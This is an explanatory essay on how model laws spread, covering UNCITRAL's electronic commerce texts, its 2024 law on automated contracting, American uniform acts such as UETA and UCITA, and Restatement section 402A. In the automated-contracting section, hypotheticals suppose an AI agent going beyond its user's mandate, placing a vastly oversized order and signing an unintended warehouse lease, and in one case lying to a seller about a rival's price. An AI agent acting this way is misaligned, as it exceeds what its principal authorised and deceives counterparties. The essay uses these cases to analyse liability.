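Even so, the model law spread quickly. Singapore passed an act based on it in 1998, two years after its adoption, which took it to step 3 on the scale of uptake. It reached step 4 with the South African judgment, by 2014 at the latest, 18 years after adoption. The Marshall Islands enacted it as recently as 2025.

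### Three later texts

UNCITRAL went on to write more specialised rules, which fewer states have adopted. The most recent is a 2024 model law on automated contracting.

| Text | Purpose | Uptake by 2026 | Scale of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Law on Electronic Commerce, 1996 | To let electronic messages satisfy requirements written for paper | 88 states | Step 3 in 1998, step 4 by 2014 |
| Model Law on Electronic Signatures, 2001 | To define reliable signatures and set duties for those who use and certify them | 40 states | Step 3 in 2001 |
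| Electronic Communications Convention, 2005 | To give electronic messages legal force in contracts between countries, by treaty | 21 parties | Step 3 in 2013, for its parties |
| Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records, 2017 | To allow electronic versions of documents whose holder can claim goods or money | 13 states | Step 3 in 2018 |

The later texts may have reached step 4 somewhere, but enforcement is harder to show. In a review of its work on electronic commerce, UNCITRAL (2025) says that the number of cases in its database applying these texts is small but increasing.

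**The signatures law** is meant to remove the uncertainty that the coffee exporter faces. Any method can count as a signature if a court later finds it reliable enough. A method that meets stricter security conditions is legally presumed reliable, so the other side has to prove that it wasn't. A public authority can also approve methods in advance. This gives businesses more certainty but creates more work for governments, since somebody has to assess the technology and supervise the companies that issue certificates. That is probably one reason why fewer than half as many states have enacted it as have enacted the electronic commerce law.

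UNCITRAL can use the word "influenced" loosely. Its list for this text includes a Peruvian law from 2000, a year before UNCITRAL adopted the model, although Peru's legislators may have worked from an earlier draft.

The 2005 convention lets countries that join it read the writing requirements in some older treaties, including the 1958 New York Convention on enforcing arbitration awards, as covering electronic messages. A model law cannot easily do this, because one country's statute cannot amend a treaty. The convention also improves the rule on signatures, so that if the exporter can prove the roaster sent and approved the email, the roaster can no longer argue that a typed name was too unreliable a method of signing.

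The convention took more than seven years to enter into force, although it needed only three ratifications. UNCITRAL lists ten more governments, including China and South Korea, that have signed it without ratifying. Some parties have also limited when it applies. Russia applies it only when the companies concerned have agreed to use it, and Thailand excludes contracts with its own state agencies.

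The convention's rules have spread further through national statutes. The notes to the 1996 list show that 34 countries have put substantive provisions of the convention into their own laws, and 26 of these had not joined it by June 2026. A country that copies the rules gets most of the domestic benefit without making a commitment to other governments. Its legislature can also change them later, so companies abroad cannot rely on the 34 statutes staying the same.

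**The transferable records law** deals with documents such as bills of lading, which shipping companies issue for cargo. Whoever holds the paper can claim the goods, so a trader can sell cargo that is still at sea by handing over the document. A computer file is easy to copy, so two people could each claim to hold it. The 2017 law therefore replaces possession of the paper with exclusive control of a single electronic record.

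This model is spreading more slowly than its predecessor. It had reached 13 states by June 2026, nine years after its adoption, while the 1996 model had reached at least 30 in the same time. UNCITRAL's list of enactments includes several partial ones. China's law covers only bills of lading and Mauritius's only bills of exchange, while the United Arab Emirates is listed because of the Abu Dhabi free zone. UNCITRAL describes the British, Chinese and Marshall Islands laws as merely influenced by the model. The model has spread slowly partly because an electronic bill of lading is useful only if the carrier, the bank and the buyer's country all recognise it, whereas any two companies can start using email.

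### Clause by clause

In January 2025 UNCITRAL's secretariat sent governments a questionnaire about their laws. Only 23 replied, and not all of them answered every question. Fifteen said that their law on electronic transactions and signatures was based on UNCITRAL texts, though three of these added "mostly" or "partly". Twenty-one let an electronic message satisfy a legal requirement for writing, 20 for a signature and 17 for an original.

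The replies suggest that UNCITRAL's principles are more widely accepted than its list of enactments indicates. Of the 23 states, 21 accept electronic writing, but twelve, including Germany, Japan and Sweden, are not listed as having enacted the 1996 model law. At least ten of those twelve must therefore accept electronic writing. Governments also tended to report more use of UNCITRAL texts than its website recorded. Either the website is incomplete or officials overstated their use of the texts, and the survey cannot show which.

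*End-to-End Trade Digitalisation* (2025), a report by the International and Comparative Law Research Center (ICLRC) in Moscow, compares the law of twelve countries and the EU with UNCITRAL's texts, provision by provision. These thirteen jurisdictions include China, India and the United States, and account for about two thirds of world output and trade. For each provision, experts recorded whether the jurisdiction had fully incorporated UNCITRAL's rule, had a different rule, or had no specific rule.

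| Provision | UNCITRAL's rule | A different rule | No specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology neutrality of communications | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Official approval of reliable services in advance | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Writing | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Satisfying a signature requirement | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Recognition of foreign certificates and signatures | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Transfer of an electronic transferable record | 2 | 1 | 10 |

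Ten of the thirteen jurisdictions had UNCITRAL's technology neutrality, but only six had its rule on writing. This is unsurprising, because a legislature can declare neutrality in one sentence without changing the outcome of any case, while the rule on writing decides whether a particular email counts as writing. The result for foreign signatures is worse for UNCITRAL, whose mandate is to harmonise international trade law. A business that signs electronically in one of these jurisdictions often cannot assume that the others will accept its signature on UNCITRAL's terms.

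The centre did not verify the study's completed questionnaires, though it cross-checked some answers between experts. It concedes that the line between UNCITRAL's rule and a different one is vague, and two experts could easily classify the same statute differently. It also examined the text of laws, not how officials and judges apply them. Because the numbers are small, a score of six does not mean much more than a score of five, but these limits are less likely to explain the gap between ten and three.

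The two inquiries covered different questions about electronic writing, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The survey found that 21 of 23 governments applied the general principle of accepting it, while the centre found that only six of thirteen jurisdictions had fully incorporated UNCITRAL's specific rule. Together, the results suggest that most countries now accept electronic writing, but on conditions that still vary.

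UNCITRAL has added to the variation by revising its own rules. The 1996 law, the 2001 law and the 2005 convention each contain a different version of the signature rule, so two countries can both follow UNCITRAL and have different signature rules. UNCITRAL (2026) acknowledges that uptake "remains uneven" and outlines a single text to combine the series. The outline keeps the 1996 non-discrimination rule almost word for word.

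### Trade agreements

Trade agreements can take away a state's freedom to ignore a model law or to repeal it after enactment. UNCITRAL's 2025 review uses a database, compiled by the trade lawyer Mira Burri and colleagues, of 465 agreements since 2000 with provisions on digital trade. Of these, 42 refer to keeping national law consistent with the 1996 model, 28 of them in binding terms. Twenty-five refer to consistency with the 2005 convention, 17 of them in binding terms. Only 13 deal with electronic transferable records, two of them in binding terms.

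The Trans-Pacific trade agreement known as the CPTPP requires each member to maintain a legal framework for electronic transactions that is consistent with the principles of either the 1996 model law or the 2005 convention. Japan is a member, and Britain joined in December 2024. Neither has a national law on UNCITRAL's list, but the agreement obliges both to follow the principles of one of the two texts. If Japan passed a law denying all legal effect to electronic contracts, another member could bring a complaint against it.

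The duty is fairly weak in practice. The wording "consistent with the principles" leaves a government free to write its own rules on signatures and originals, and the coffee exporter could not sue under the agreement, because only governments can bring a case. No dispute over such a clause seems to have reached a panel. Binding clauses are also still uncommon, appearing in 28 of the agreements in the database, or about 6 per cent, though UNCITRAL reports that newer agreements tend to contain stronger commitments.

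Most governments that accept these clauses probably have compatible laws already, so the clauses mainly make those laws harder to reverse. A country with no such law can face pressure to pass one as a condition of membership. In that case, the obligation comes from the trade agreement, and the country can meet it by adopting the model law.

### Would states have passed these laws anyway?

Every government that wanted online trade had a reason to accept electronic contracts, with or without a model from UNCITRAL. The EU is the best evidence that governments could have done so without one. It adopted a directive on electronic signatures in 1999 and replaced it in 2014 with a regulation, known as eIDAS, that applies directly in every member state. The regulation gives a "qualified" signature the same legal effect throughout the EU as a handwritten one, provided it is backed by a certificate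 from a supervised provider. No EU member appears on UNCITRAL's list of states with legislation based on its 2001 model law on electronic signatures, and none seems to be worse off as a result.

Courts could also apply some existing laws to electronic communications. In 2012 the English Court of Appeal held that a chain of emails could satisfy a 1677 statute requiring guarantees to be in writing and signed. The model law's drafters expected that its rule on forming contracts would merely state the obvious in some countries.

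The EU's 1999 directive forbids denying legal effect to a signature "solely on the grounds" that it is electronic, a phrase UNCITRAL had used in its 1996 model law. The shared wording suggests borrowing, though the two groups of drafters followed each other's work and could have drawn on a common source. The EU also has a legislature that can bind many countries at once, which most of the world lacks.

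The 1985 recommendation is the best evidence on the other side. It gave governments much the same advice as the 1996 model law, but no text to copy, and it achieved little in the following years. However, the internet became commercially important in the mid-1990s, so the model law may have done better partly because of its timing.

For large economies, the model law probably affected the wording and timing of legislation more than the result. It likely mattered most in small states such as Vanuatu and Kiribati, which have few legislative drafters and little reason to invent their own rules on electronic signatures. UNCITRAL's secretariat also offers to help governments prepare their bills. Small states make up much of the count of 88 but account for very little world trade.

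## The UN model law on automated contracting

UNCITRAL's 1996 model law lets people make contracts by email. In July 2024, UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which covers contracts that software, including AI, makes without human review. Government delegates wrote both texts in much the same way, so the new one is an early test of whether the method that worked for email also works for AI.

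### From work programme to resolution

In 2018 the Czech government proposed that UNCITRAL's secretariat monitor legal developments on AI and on smart contracts (programs that can carry out a contract automatically). The secretariat explored the subject for two years, and in 2021 UNCITRAL put automated contracting on its work programme. According to the guide published with the law (UNCITRAL 2025), UNCITRAL told its working group on electronic commerce in 2022 to collect the relevant rules from earlier UNCITRAL texts before looking for new ones. One of those texts, the 2005 convention on electronic communications, already recognises contracts that computers form without human review.

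The working group wrote a set of principles, discussed them in January 2023 with people who design and run automated systems, and revised them twice. In October 2023 it asked the secretariat to turn them into articles. UNCITRAL adopted the text by consensus on 11 July 2024, three years after putting the subject on its programme.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) without a vote on 4 December 2024. The resolution recommends that all states give the law "favourable consideration" when they write or revise legislation on electronic commerce, but it does not require them to do anything. The Assembly had recommended UNCITRAL's earlier model laws on electronic commerce in the same words, with very uneven results.

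### What the drafters left out

The work went quickly, probably in part because the delegates dropped or weakened the most difficult rules. Contract law often depends on what a party knew or intended, which is hard to establish if a computer acted alone. Under one draft article, judges would have had to look at how the system was designed and operated. Some delegates objected that this was guidance, not a rule, and that the parties were unlikely to have such information, especially if another company ran the system. UNCITRAL deleted the article and left the matter to judges.

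The delegates also considered requiring parties to disclose information about their systems, but Article 9 only preserves any such duty in other laws. They considered making a system's operator responsible for the system's compliance with the law, but Article 10 provides only that a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a rule just because it used an automated system.

Delegates disagreed most about actions that the user of a system did not expect. Some called the draft rule on such actions "unworkable in practice" and feared it would upset basic principles of contract law, according to the report of the session that adopted the law (UNCITRAL, 2024). Others thought it would give businesses more confidence in automated systems. The delegates compromised by making the rule optional.

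The idea for this rule came from a dissenting judge in Singapore. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange there, let software run by B2C2, a trading company, sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. In 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known and intended, found that he had not been trying to profit from anyone's mistake, and ruled for B2C2. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. UNCITRAL's optional article is closer to his approach than to the majority's.

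### An order for 10,000 towels

Suppose a small hotel uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The hotel wants 100 towels, but the agent orders 10,000 from a wholesaler, whose own software accepts immediately. Nobody at either company notices until the towels are delivered. The law governing the sale includes every provision of the model law.

Under Article 5, a contract cannot be denied validity "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" when the software formed it. So the hotel cannot escape the contract just by showing that nobody approved the order. Article 6 gives similar protection to contracts written in computer code and to terms that depend on changing data. If the wholesaler's price followed the market price of cotton minute by minute, that alone would not invalidate the contract.

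Article 7 determines whose order it was. If the two companies have agreed on a procedure, for example by accepting the rules of an online marketplace, that procedure applies. Otherwise the order belongs to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, among other things. Here that person is almost certainly the hotel, even if a software company runs the agent as a service. The hotel cannot deny that the order was its own merely because the result was unexpected.

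The hotel's best defence is the optional Article 8. The wholesaler cannot rely on the order if two conditions are met:

- The hotel could not reasonably have expected its agent to place such an order.
- The wholesaler knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the hotel did not expect it.

The hotel will probably succeed if it has bought about 100 towels from this wholesaler every spring for five years. It will probably fail if it is a new customer and the wholesaler ships orders of 10,000 every day. It may also fail if the agent made a similar error last month and the hotel still set no spending limit, because a judge could find that the hotel should have expected another error.

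The wholesaler cannot show that the second condition is unmet just by proving that no employee read the order, because the test includes what the wholesaler should have known. But it is unclear what a seller should know about a customer's expectations when software handles the whole sale, a difficulty some delegates stressed. Article 8 also applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. A wholesaler or marketplace could therefore write terms that make buyers responsible for every error by their agents, unless another law, such as one protecting consumers, prevents it.

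If the hotel succeeds, the wholesaler cannot demand payment for 10,000 towels. National law determines whether the hotel must still buy 100, who pays to send the rest back, and whether the hotel can claim compensation from the company that supplied the agent. If the legislature had left out Article 8, the hotel would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which in some countries may help only if the seller actually knew about the error.

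The result could be different if a hotel employee had typed two extra zeros. If the employee typed them on the wholesaler's website and the site gave no chance to correct the error, the 2005 convention would let the hotel withdraw it, provided that the hotel acted promptly and had not benefited from the goods. If the employee typed them into the hotel's own agent, neither rule would be likely to help. The convention's rule covers only errors made when dealing with the other party's system, and the hotel should have expected its agent to follow instructions.

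### Agents that negotiate on their own

The definition in Article 1 is broad enough for an AI agent that bargains over price. It covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene, including one that may respond differently to the same input. The drafters avoided the term "artificial intelligence", partly to keep the text technology-neutral. They also avoided "autonomous", which might imply that a system has a will of its own. They regard the system as a tool whose actions are always attributed to a person or company.

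The other articles fit less well. When the delegates were drafting, businesses used automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk deals, often under rules agreed beforehand, though the delegates expected AI systems to devise negotiating strategies eventually. If the hotel tells its agent to keep it supplied with linen as cheaply as possible, and the agent signs a five-year lease on a warehouse, it is unclear whether the hotel used the agent "for that purpose". The delegates disagreed about whether these words meant contracting in general or the particular action, and the final text does not specify. The lease would probably still belong to the hotel, because nobody else has a closer connection to it.

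Article 8 is also harder to apply to a negotiating agent, because a user who lets an agent bargain cannot predict the terms it will accept. The guide mentions a view from the negotiations that an action is unexpected if the user would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. That test would probably cover the warehouse lease, but not a slightly disappointing price for towels.

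Suppose the agent falsely tells the wholesaler that a competitor has offered towels at half the price. Fraud usually requires someone who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and perhaps nobody at the hotel knew the statement had been made. Article 10 prevents the hotel from using the software as an excuse for breaking a rule, but it does not establish what the hotel knew. The deleted article on state of mind would have given a judge a starting point for deciding that.

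Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that earlier UNCITRAL texts do not deal adequately with AI's autonomy and that the new law is meant to fill this gap. The law largely fills it on the validity of contracts that agents make, but much less on how agents behave while negotiating.

### Enabling AI agents without regulating them

The model law does not regulate the safety of AI systems and contains no requirements for testing, security or human oversight. Under Article 2, it gives way to any law on the "design, commissioning, operation or use of automated systems", and commissioning includes training and testing. For example, it would not override a country's ban on AI agents selling insurance. UNCITRAL's 2025 review of its texts on electronic commerce describes them all as enabling rather than regulating.

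Article 7 may make businesses somewhat more careful, because a hotel that has to pay for its AI agent's mistakes has a reason to set a spending limit. But the law's main purpose is to remove legal doubts about automated contracts, which should make companies more willing to use AI agents. Even if a hundred countries enacted it, that would be weak evidence that governments would accept expert-written limits on the companies that develop AI.

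### Uptake since 2024

No country appears to have enacted the law. The status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September lists enactments of eleven model laws but has no column for this one. The table may be incomplete, because UNCITRAL depends partly on governments to report their legislation.

The most important development is the Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade and Guide to Enactment* (2025), which combines most of UNCITRAL's rules on electronic commerce in one bill for the Commonwealth's 56 member countries. It covers electronic documents, signatures, identity services and transferable records, and sections 14 to 16 repeat the main rules on automated contracting almost word for word. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the new model law replaces a 2002 model that had helped member states implement UNCITRAL's 1996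 law.

The Commonwealth text could bring the rules on automated contracting into national law as part of a larger package, because a government that mainly wants electronic bills of lading might enact the whole bill. But the text is itself only a model, and wealthier members may ignore it. Slaw reports that Canada has not adopted any of UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce since the first.

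The Commonwealth drafters made changes too. They dropped UNCITRAL's general reliability test for electronic signatures because it could invalidate genuine ones, which adds yet another version of the signature rule. Their section on unexpected actions appears to contain a drafting error. UNCITRAL preserves other laws and agreements in a separate paragraph, but the Commonwealth version lists that paragraph as if it were a third condition the hotel had to meet. The bracket that should open the optional text is also missing. A small country with few legislative drafters could easily copy both mistakes.

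UNCITRAL's secretariat has also included the rules in a single text it is preparing, which would combine the whole series. Its outline of May 2026 reproduces the articles on recognition, computer code, attribution and unexpected actions. The outline suggests that the attribution rule could also apply outside contracts, to any message an automated system generates. The secretariat proposed sending the text to the working group on electronic commerce, so the rules could still change before many countries have enacted them.

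### A gap in the law or a lack of demand?

The Moscow research centre ICLRC included the 2024 law in its comparison of thirteen jurisdictions. It found fewer national rules on automated contracting than on most other subjects it examined.

| Subject | Article | UNCITRAL's rule | A different rule | No specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of automated contracts | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Computer code and changing data | 6 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
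| Attribution | 7 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Unexpected actions | 8 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| No escape from other laws | 10 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The experts sent most of their answers by early March 2025, about three months after the General Assembly's resolution. The few matches therefore almost certainly come from older laws and are not evidence that anyone copied the model law. UNCITRAL surveyed governments at about the same time, with similar results. Six said their law had provisions on automation in contracts, seven said it partly did, eight said it did not, and one said the position was unclear.

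ICLRC calls subjects with few national rules "growth areas", where UNCITRAL's texts could become the international standard. This is plausible, because a legislature with no rule of its own has nothing to repeal and no officials or companies attached to an old system. Setting a standard is much harder for foreign signatures, because most of the thirteen jurisdictions already have their own rules.

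But a country with no specific rule can still have general law that applies. The hotel could rely on the law of mistake, and many legislatures may consider that enough. Some UNCITRAL delegates similarly argued that businesses usually deal with unexpected actions in their own agreements and that a new rule would add little. Most of the thirteen jurisdictions also had no specific rule on the transfer of transferable records, yet UNCITRAL's model law on those records has spread slowly.

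There is some organised demand for reform. GTR's *Governments ‘must look beyond MLETR’ in digital trade drive* reports on a paper in which an industry-led centre warned that electronic trade documents also depend on modern laws on contract formation and automated systems. That warning supports reforming digital trade law generally, but doesn't make a case for a rule on unexpected orders. The gap on unexpected actions is probably better evidence of weak demand so far than of an opportunity for UNCITRAL. A few expensive mistakes by AI agents could change that quickly, especially if courts in different countries reached different results.

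The law is at step 1 on the scale of uptake. The Commonwealth's use of it is an argument for step 2, but the Commonwealth guide attributes its views to its authors and not to their institutions, and no government or court is known to have relied on the law in a decision. It is also behind the 1996 model law and the 2017 law on transferable records, which were each first enacted within about two years. By September 2026 the 2024 law had gone almost 26 months without a recorded enactment. It is too early to call the law a failure, since the 2005 convention also started slowly before many countries copied its main rules.

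## American uniform acts and the restatement on defective products

American drafters have to persuade individual states, much as UNCITRAL has to persuade countries, because most contract and injury law in the United States is state law. Congress cannot order a state to pass a statute, and no single court has the last word on the law of all fifty states. A text that Congress does not enact becomes national law only if the states adopt it one by one.

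### The commission and the institute

The Uniform Law Commission drafts uniform acts for state legislatures. The states founded it in 1892, and in 1999 it still used the name National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. It has more than 500 members, all of them lawyers, according to the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau (2024). Most are practitioners, judges or law professors, and some also sit in state legislatures. The Commission's website says that the governor appoints them in most states and that they work unpaid. The full membership reviews each draft section by section at two or more annual meetings, and then each of the 53 state and territorial delegations casts one vote, as LegiSource's *The Uniform Law Process Takes its Time* (2015) describes. The commissioners then lobby for the act in their home jurisdictions.

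The American Law Institute writes mainly for judges. Lawyers and academics founded it in 1923, and it chooses its own members. It mainly produces restatements of case law. Maxeiner (2009), in *Uniform Law and Its Impact on National Laws*, points out that judges adopt restatements one rule at a time, as cases require.

A uniform act becomes law in a state only after a majority in each chamber passes it and, usually, the governor signs it. Any group that lost the argument during drafting can try again in each of the fifty state legislatures, where it only has to stop the bill. A restatement rule becomes law when a majority of a state's supreme court adopts it in one suitable lawsuit. Opponents have no bill to amend and less opportunity to lobby, and the court applies the rule at once to the parties in front of it.

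### Electronic transactions

In July 1999 the commission approved two acts on computers and commerce. The shorter, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), drew partly on UNCITRAL's 1996 model law. *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (Gabriel, 2000) compares the act with the model law. Gabriel sat on the drafting committee from its creation in 1997, about two years before the act was approved.

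Under the act, as under UNCITRAL's text, nobody may deny a contract, record or signature legal effect solely because it is electronic. Clicking an "I agree" button can count as signing. The act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and it does not change the rest of contract law. It also provides that two computer programs can form a contract even if no person knows about it at the time. UNCITRAL adopted a separate model law on that subject 25 years later.

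Almost nobody stood to lose much from electronic contracts. Banks, insurers and online shops could stop keeping paper, and customers who preferred paper could refuse to deal electronically. Consumer groups worried that people would miss important notices sent by email, but had no reason to oppose the contracts themselves.

California passed the act within months. According to the dates on UNCITRAL's list, 24 states had enacted it by the end of 2000 and 38 by the end of 2001. Washington followed in 2020. Illinois became the 49th state to enact it in June 2021, when it repealed its own older electronic signature law (DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021)). New York still relies on a separate statute from 1999.

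The act therefore reached step 3 on the scale of uptake in the year it was finished. It reached step 4 by 2005, when a federal court in Missouri applied it to a meat company that had negotiated a supply contract by email and then denied that the contract was binding. The judge held that the emails were signed writings and ordered the company to keep supplying.

### Software licences

The second act, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), was harder to produce. American sales law was written for physical goods and fitted software badly, because software companies usually license their programs instead of selling them. The commission and the Institute spent years drafting a new part of the Uniform Commercial Code, the body of commercial law that nearly every state has enacted. Academics, consumer groups and several industries criticised the drafts from the beginning (Kobayashi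 and Ribstein (1999), in *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales*). The Institute eventually withdrew its support, and the commission issued the text alone as a freestanding act (Flores (2003), in *UCITA Revealed*).

Suppose an insurance office in Iowa buys a boxed billing program with the licence inside. Under the licence, the maker owes nothing if the program loses data, the office may not resell its copy, and Virginia law governs any dispute. UCITA made such a licence enforceable once the buyer had a chance to read it and clicked to accept, even if that chance came after payment. A buyer who refused the terms could return the program for a refund and expenses. The original text also allowed a software company, under certain conditions, to disable a customer's program remotely during a dispute.

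Software publishers gained standard terms they could rely on across the country. The act posed more risk to their customers, including large companies that ran on licensed software. Libraries expected licences to take away rights that copyright law gave them, such as the right to lend, and they helped found a national coalition against the act, Americans for Fair Electronic Commerce Transactions. The attorneys general of more than twenty states also objected.

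The opponents' case was weaker than it sounded on some points. Maxeiner notes that many of the provisions they attacked did not go beyond existing law, and a federal appeals court had already enforced a licence packed inside a software box in 1996. But the law was unsettled. *Contracts*, in EFF's Internet Law Treatise, reports that in 2001 a federal court in California rejected the theory behind the act and treated a software transaction as a sale. A statute would have settled such questions in the publishers' favour, so their customers had good reason to prefer that the law stay unsettled.

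Virginia and Maryland enacted UCITA by April 2000. Lawyers at Wiggin and Dana reported in *UCITA* that most states were generally expected to follow within five years, but no other state passed the act. Virginia delayed its law's effective date and commissioned a study, for which the Virginia General Assembly heard from groups including the state's consumer council and the attorney general's office.

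The act could have national effects without being passed in every state. Reed Smith (1999) warned that if the home states of large software publishers passed it, a publisher could write that state's law into its licences and apply it to customers everywhere. Other states responded with "bomb-shelter" laws. Iowa's lets a resident reject a clause that would apply another state's law to a software contract and have Iowa law apply instead. The office in the example could therefore reject the Virginia clause, but it would still have to argue about the rest of the licence under Iowa law.

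WilmerHale's *Proposed Uniform State Licensing Law Is Losing Ground* counts three states with laws barring the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), and *Support for UCITA erodes further* (2003) lists four: Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont. Iowa and North Carolina put theirs in the same chapter as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the commission's other 1999 act, which both states adopted.

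The commission tried to save its text by making 38 amendments, according to the encyclopedia entry *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*. One protected customers who publicly criticised a program's performance. In September 2002 the commission's executive board took UCITA off the list of acts that commissioners were actively promoting, though its president still talked of pursuing it the next year (*UCITA; Virginia and Maryland Enactments Remain in Effect*). In February 2003 the commission withdrew the act from a debate at the American Bar Association, whose support it normally seeks. On 31 July 2003 it gave up, citing a lack of acceptance and widespread political opposition (Law Journal Newsletters, *Develoments of Note*, 2003).

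UCITA is at step 3 in Virginia and Maryland, where it remains in force but courts have rarely had to apply it. It never got past step 1 in other states. It may still have affected policy somewhat, since four legislatures that might otherwise have left software contracts alone passed laws to block it.

### The effect of the federal E-Sign Act

The same commission wrote both acts by the same procedure and finished them in the same month, so its drafting method cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The successful act faced little organised opposition, while the failed one faced a great deal, but the successful act also had help from Congress.

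President Clinton signed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, known as E-Sign, on 30 June 2000. It gave electronic contracts and signatures in interstate commerce much the same protection as the uniform act. Unlike the uniform act, it required a business to get a consumer's consent before sending legally required notices electronically (FindLaw's *Law Catches Up With E-Commerce*). Congress allowed each state to replace the main federal rules with state law, either by enacting the commission's official text or by writing an alternative that was consistent with the federal act and did not favour a particular technology. Enacting the official text was the safest choice for a legislature that wanted to keep control of the subject.

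That offer probably helps explain the 14 enactments of 2001, but it came too late to explain the earlier ones. FindLaw's *e-Contracts*, written shortly before E-Sign took effect in October 2000, already counts 22 states that had enacted the uniform act. Some of those legislatures may have acted to forestall Congress, which had been working on its bill since 1999. Maxeiner reports a similar explanation for the Uniform Commercial Code, that the states accepted it as a lesser evil than federal law.

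E-Sign also made the uniform act less necessary. From October 2000 an electronic contract between businesses in different states was valid whether or not either state had passed its own law. Illinois and Washington waited two decades without obvious harm to their online trade. I think the federal act explains much of the speed of adoption after 2000 and discouraged states from rewriting the text, but the early enactments suggest that most states would have passed some version anyway. UCITA had no comparable federal law behind it, though I doubt one would have ended the opposition from the libraries and the insurers.

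### How often states enact uniform acts

The Uniform Law Commission proposed about 200 acts in its first century. Maxeiner, citing a 1991 study by the law professor James J. White, reports that only about a tenth of them were adopted by at least forty states, and more than half by fewer than ten. Commercial acts did fairly well from the start, while divorce acts failed. Adoption also varies by state. *Wisconsin's Role in the Uniform Law Commission* (Gary and Rosenberg, 2021) reports that Wisconsin had enacted at least 147 of more than 300 acts by 2021.

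Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996), in *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, found that states tend to enact the proposals for which the benefits of uniformity outweigh the costs. That fits electronic signatures, since a signature is of little use if it is valid in one state but not the next. It fits software licences less well. Publishers sell the same program everywhere and would save money under a single law, but uniformity mostly benefits those who like the rule being adopted.

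Kobayashi and Ribstein were later harsher about the commission. In *Law as a Byproduct* (2011), they argue that the commission's drafting committees are a convenient place for interest groups to bargain because they have to be small enough to agree on wording. UCITA supports this criticism, but it also shows that capturing a committee is not always enough, because the publishers who did well in the drafting lost in nearly every state.

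The commission's newer technology acts have had equally mixed results.

| Text | Subject | States that have enacted it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, 1999 | Electronic records and signatures | 49 |
| UCITA, 1999 | Software licences | 2 |
| Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act, 2019 | Self-driving cars | Apparently none |
| Uniform Personal Data Protection Act, 2021 | Companies' use of personal data | Apparently none |
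| Amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code, 2022 | Digital assets, such as cryptocurrency | More than half by the end of 2025 |

The vehicles act would have required a company to register with the state as responsible for its automated cars, and would have treated that company as the driver under traffic law. But more than twenty states had already passed their own laws on self-driving cars, some of them to attract manufacturers, and had little reason to replace them.

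The data act also arrived late, after California had passed a broad privacy law in 2018 and Virginia another in early 2021. The commission proposed a lighter law that let companies use data without consent for purposes compatible with the reason they had collected it. Privacy advocates thought this too weak, and businesses were already adapting to the state laws. About twenty states have since passed general privacy laws, most of which resemble Virginia's.

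The digital assets amendments faced less opposition. Under the old code, a lender who accepted cryptocurrency as security could not be sure of having a better claim than the borrower's other creditors. The amendments give priority to a lender who has control of the asset, which roughly means the exclusive power to transfer it. An honest buyer who pays and takes control also keeps the asset free of earlier claims. Banks wanted this certainty, and hardly anyone opposed it on commercial grounds. South Dakota's governor still vetoed the bill in 2023, arguing that it would clear the way for a government digital currency, an objection the drafters had not foreseen.

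### Section 402A

In 1944 the California Supreme Court ruled for a waitress who had cut her hand when a bottle of Coca-Cola exploded. Like most people hurt by a product, she had no contract with its maker, so she could not sue for breach of warranty. To win a negligence claim, she had to show that the bottler had been careless, though she had never seen its factory. The majority let a jury infer carelessness from the accident. Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately that the bottler should be liable even if it had been careful.

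Twenty years later the Institute adopted something close to Traynor's view. Section 402A of its second restatement of tort law, the law of civil injuries, makes a business liable for physical harm from "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". This is strict liability, so the seller pays even if it took all possible care and had no contract with the victim. The waitress would need to prove only that the bottle was dangerously defective when the company sold it and that the defect caused her injury.

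William Prosser, the scholar in charge of the text, was supposed to restate the law. His 1961 and 1962 drafts covered only food and products for intimate bodily use, where courts had long been more generous to plaintiffs, but the 1964 version covered every product. He cited forty cases to show that the law was already moving this way, and apparently nobody checked them for two decades. *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025) recounts that George Priest of Yale then found only three that clearly supported strict liability for products and five more that possibly did. In the other 32, the courts had only loosened the older rules on contract and negligence.

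One of the three was Traynor's own. In 1963 he had persuaded his whole court to apply strict liability to a power tool that threw a piece of wood at its user's head. So Prosser could point to a real but very recent trend, and the section was closer to a proposal for new law than to a restatement. Some scholars think the Institute knew this and meant to hurry the courts along.

State courts adopted the section quickly. Pennsylvania's supreme court did so in 1966, two years after the Institute approved it, in a short opinion that revived the claim of a man injured by an exploding beer keg. That decision took the rule to steps 3 and 4 together, because the court applied it to companies that had fought the claim. Fourteen states had accepted the rule within three years, and 41 within ten. In 1973 Montana's court called it a major change in the state's law but adopted it, noting that a majority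 of states had already done so. Five states did not adopt it and instead helped injured consumers by relaxing the law of warranty.

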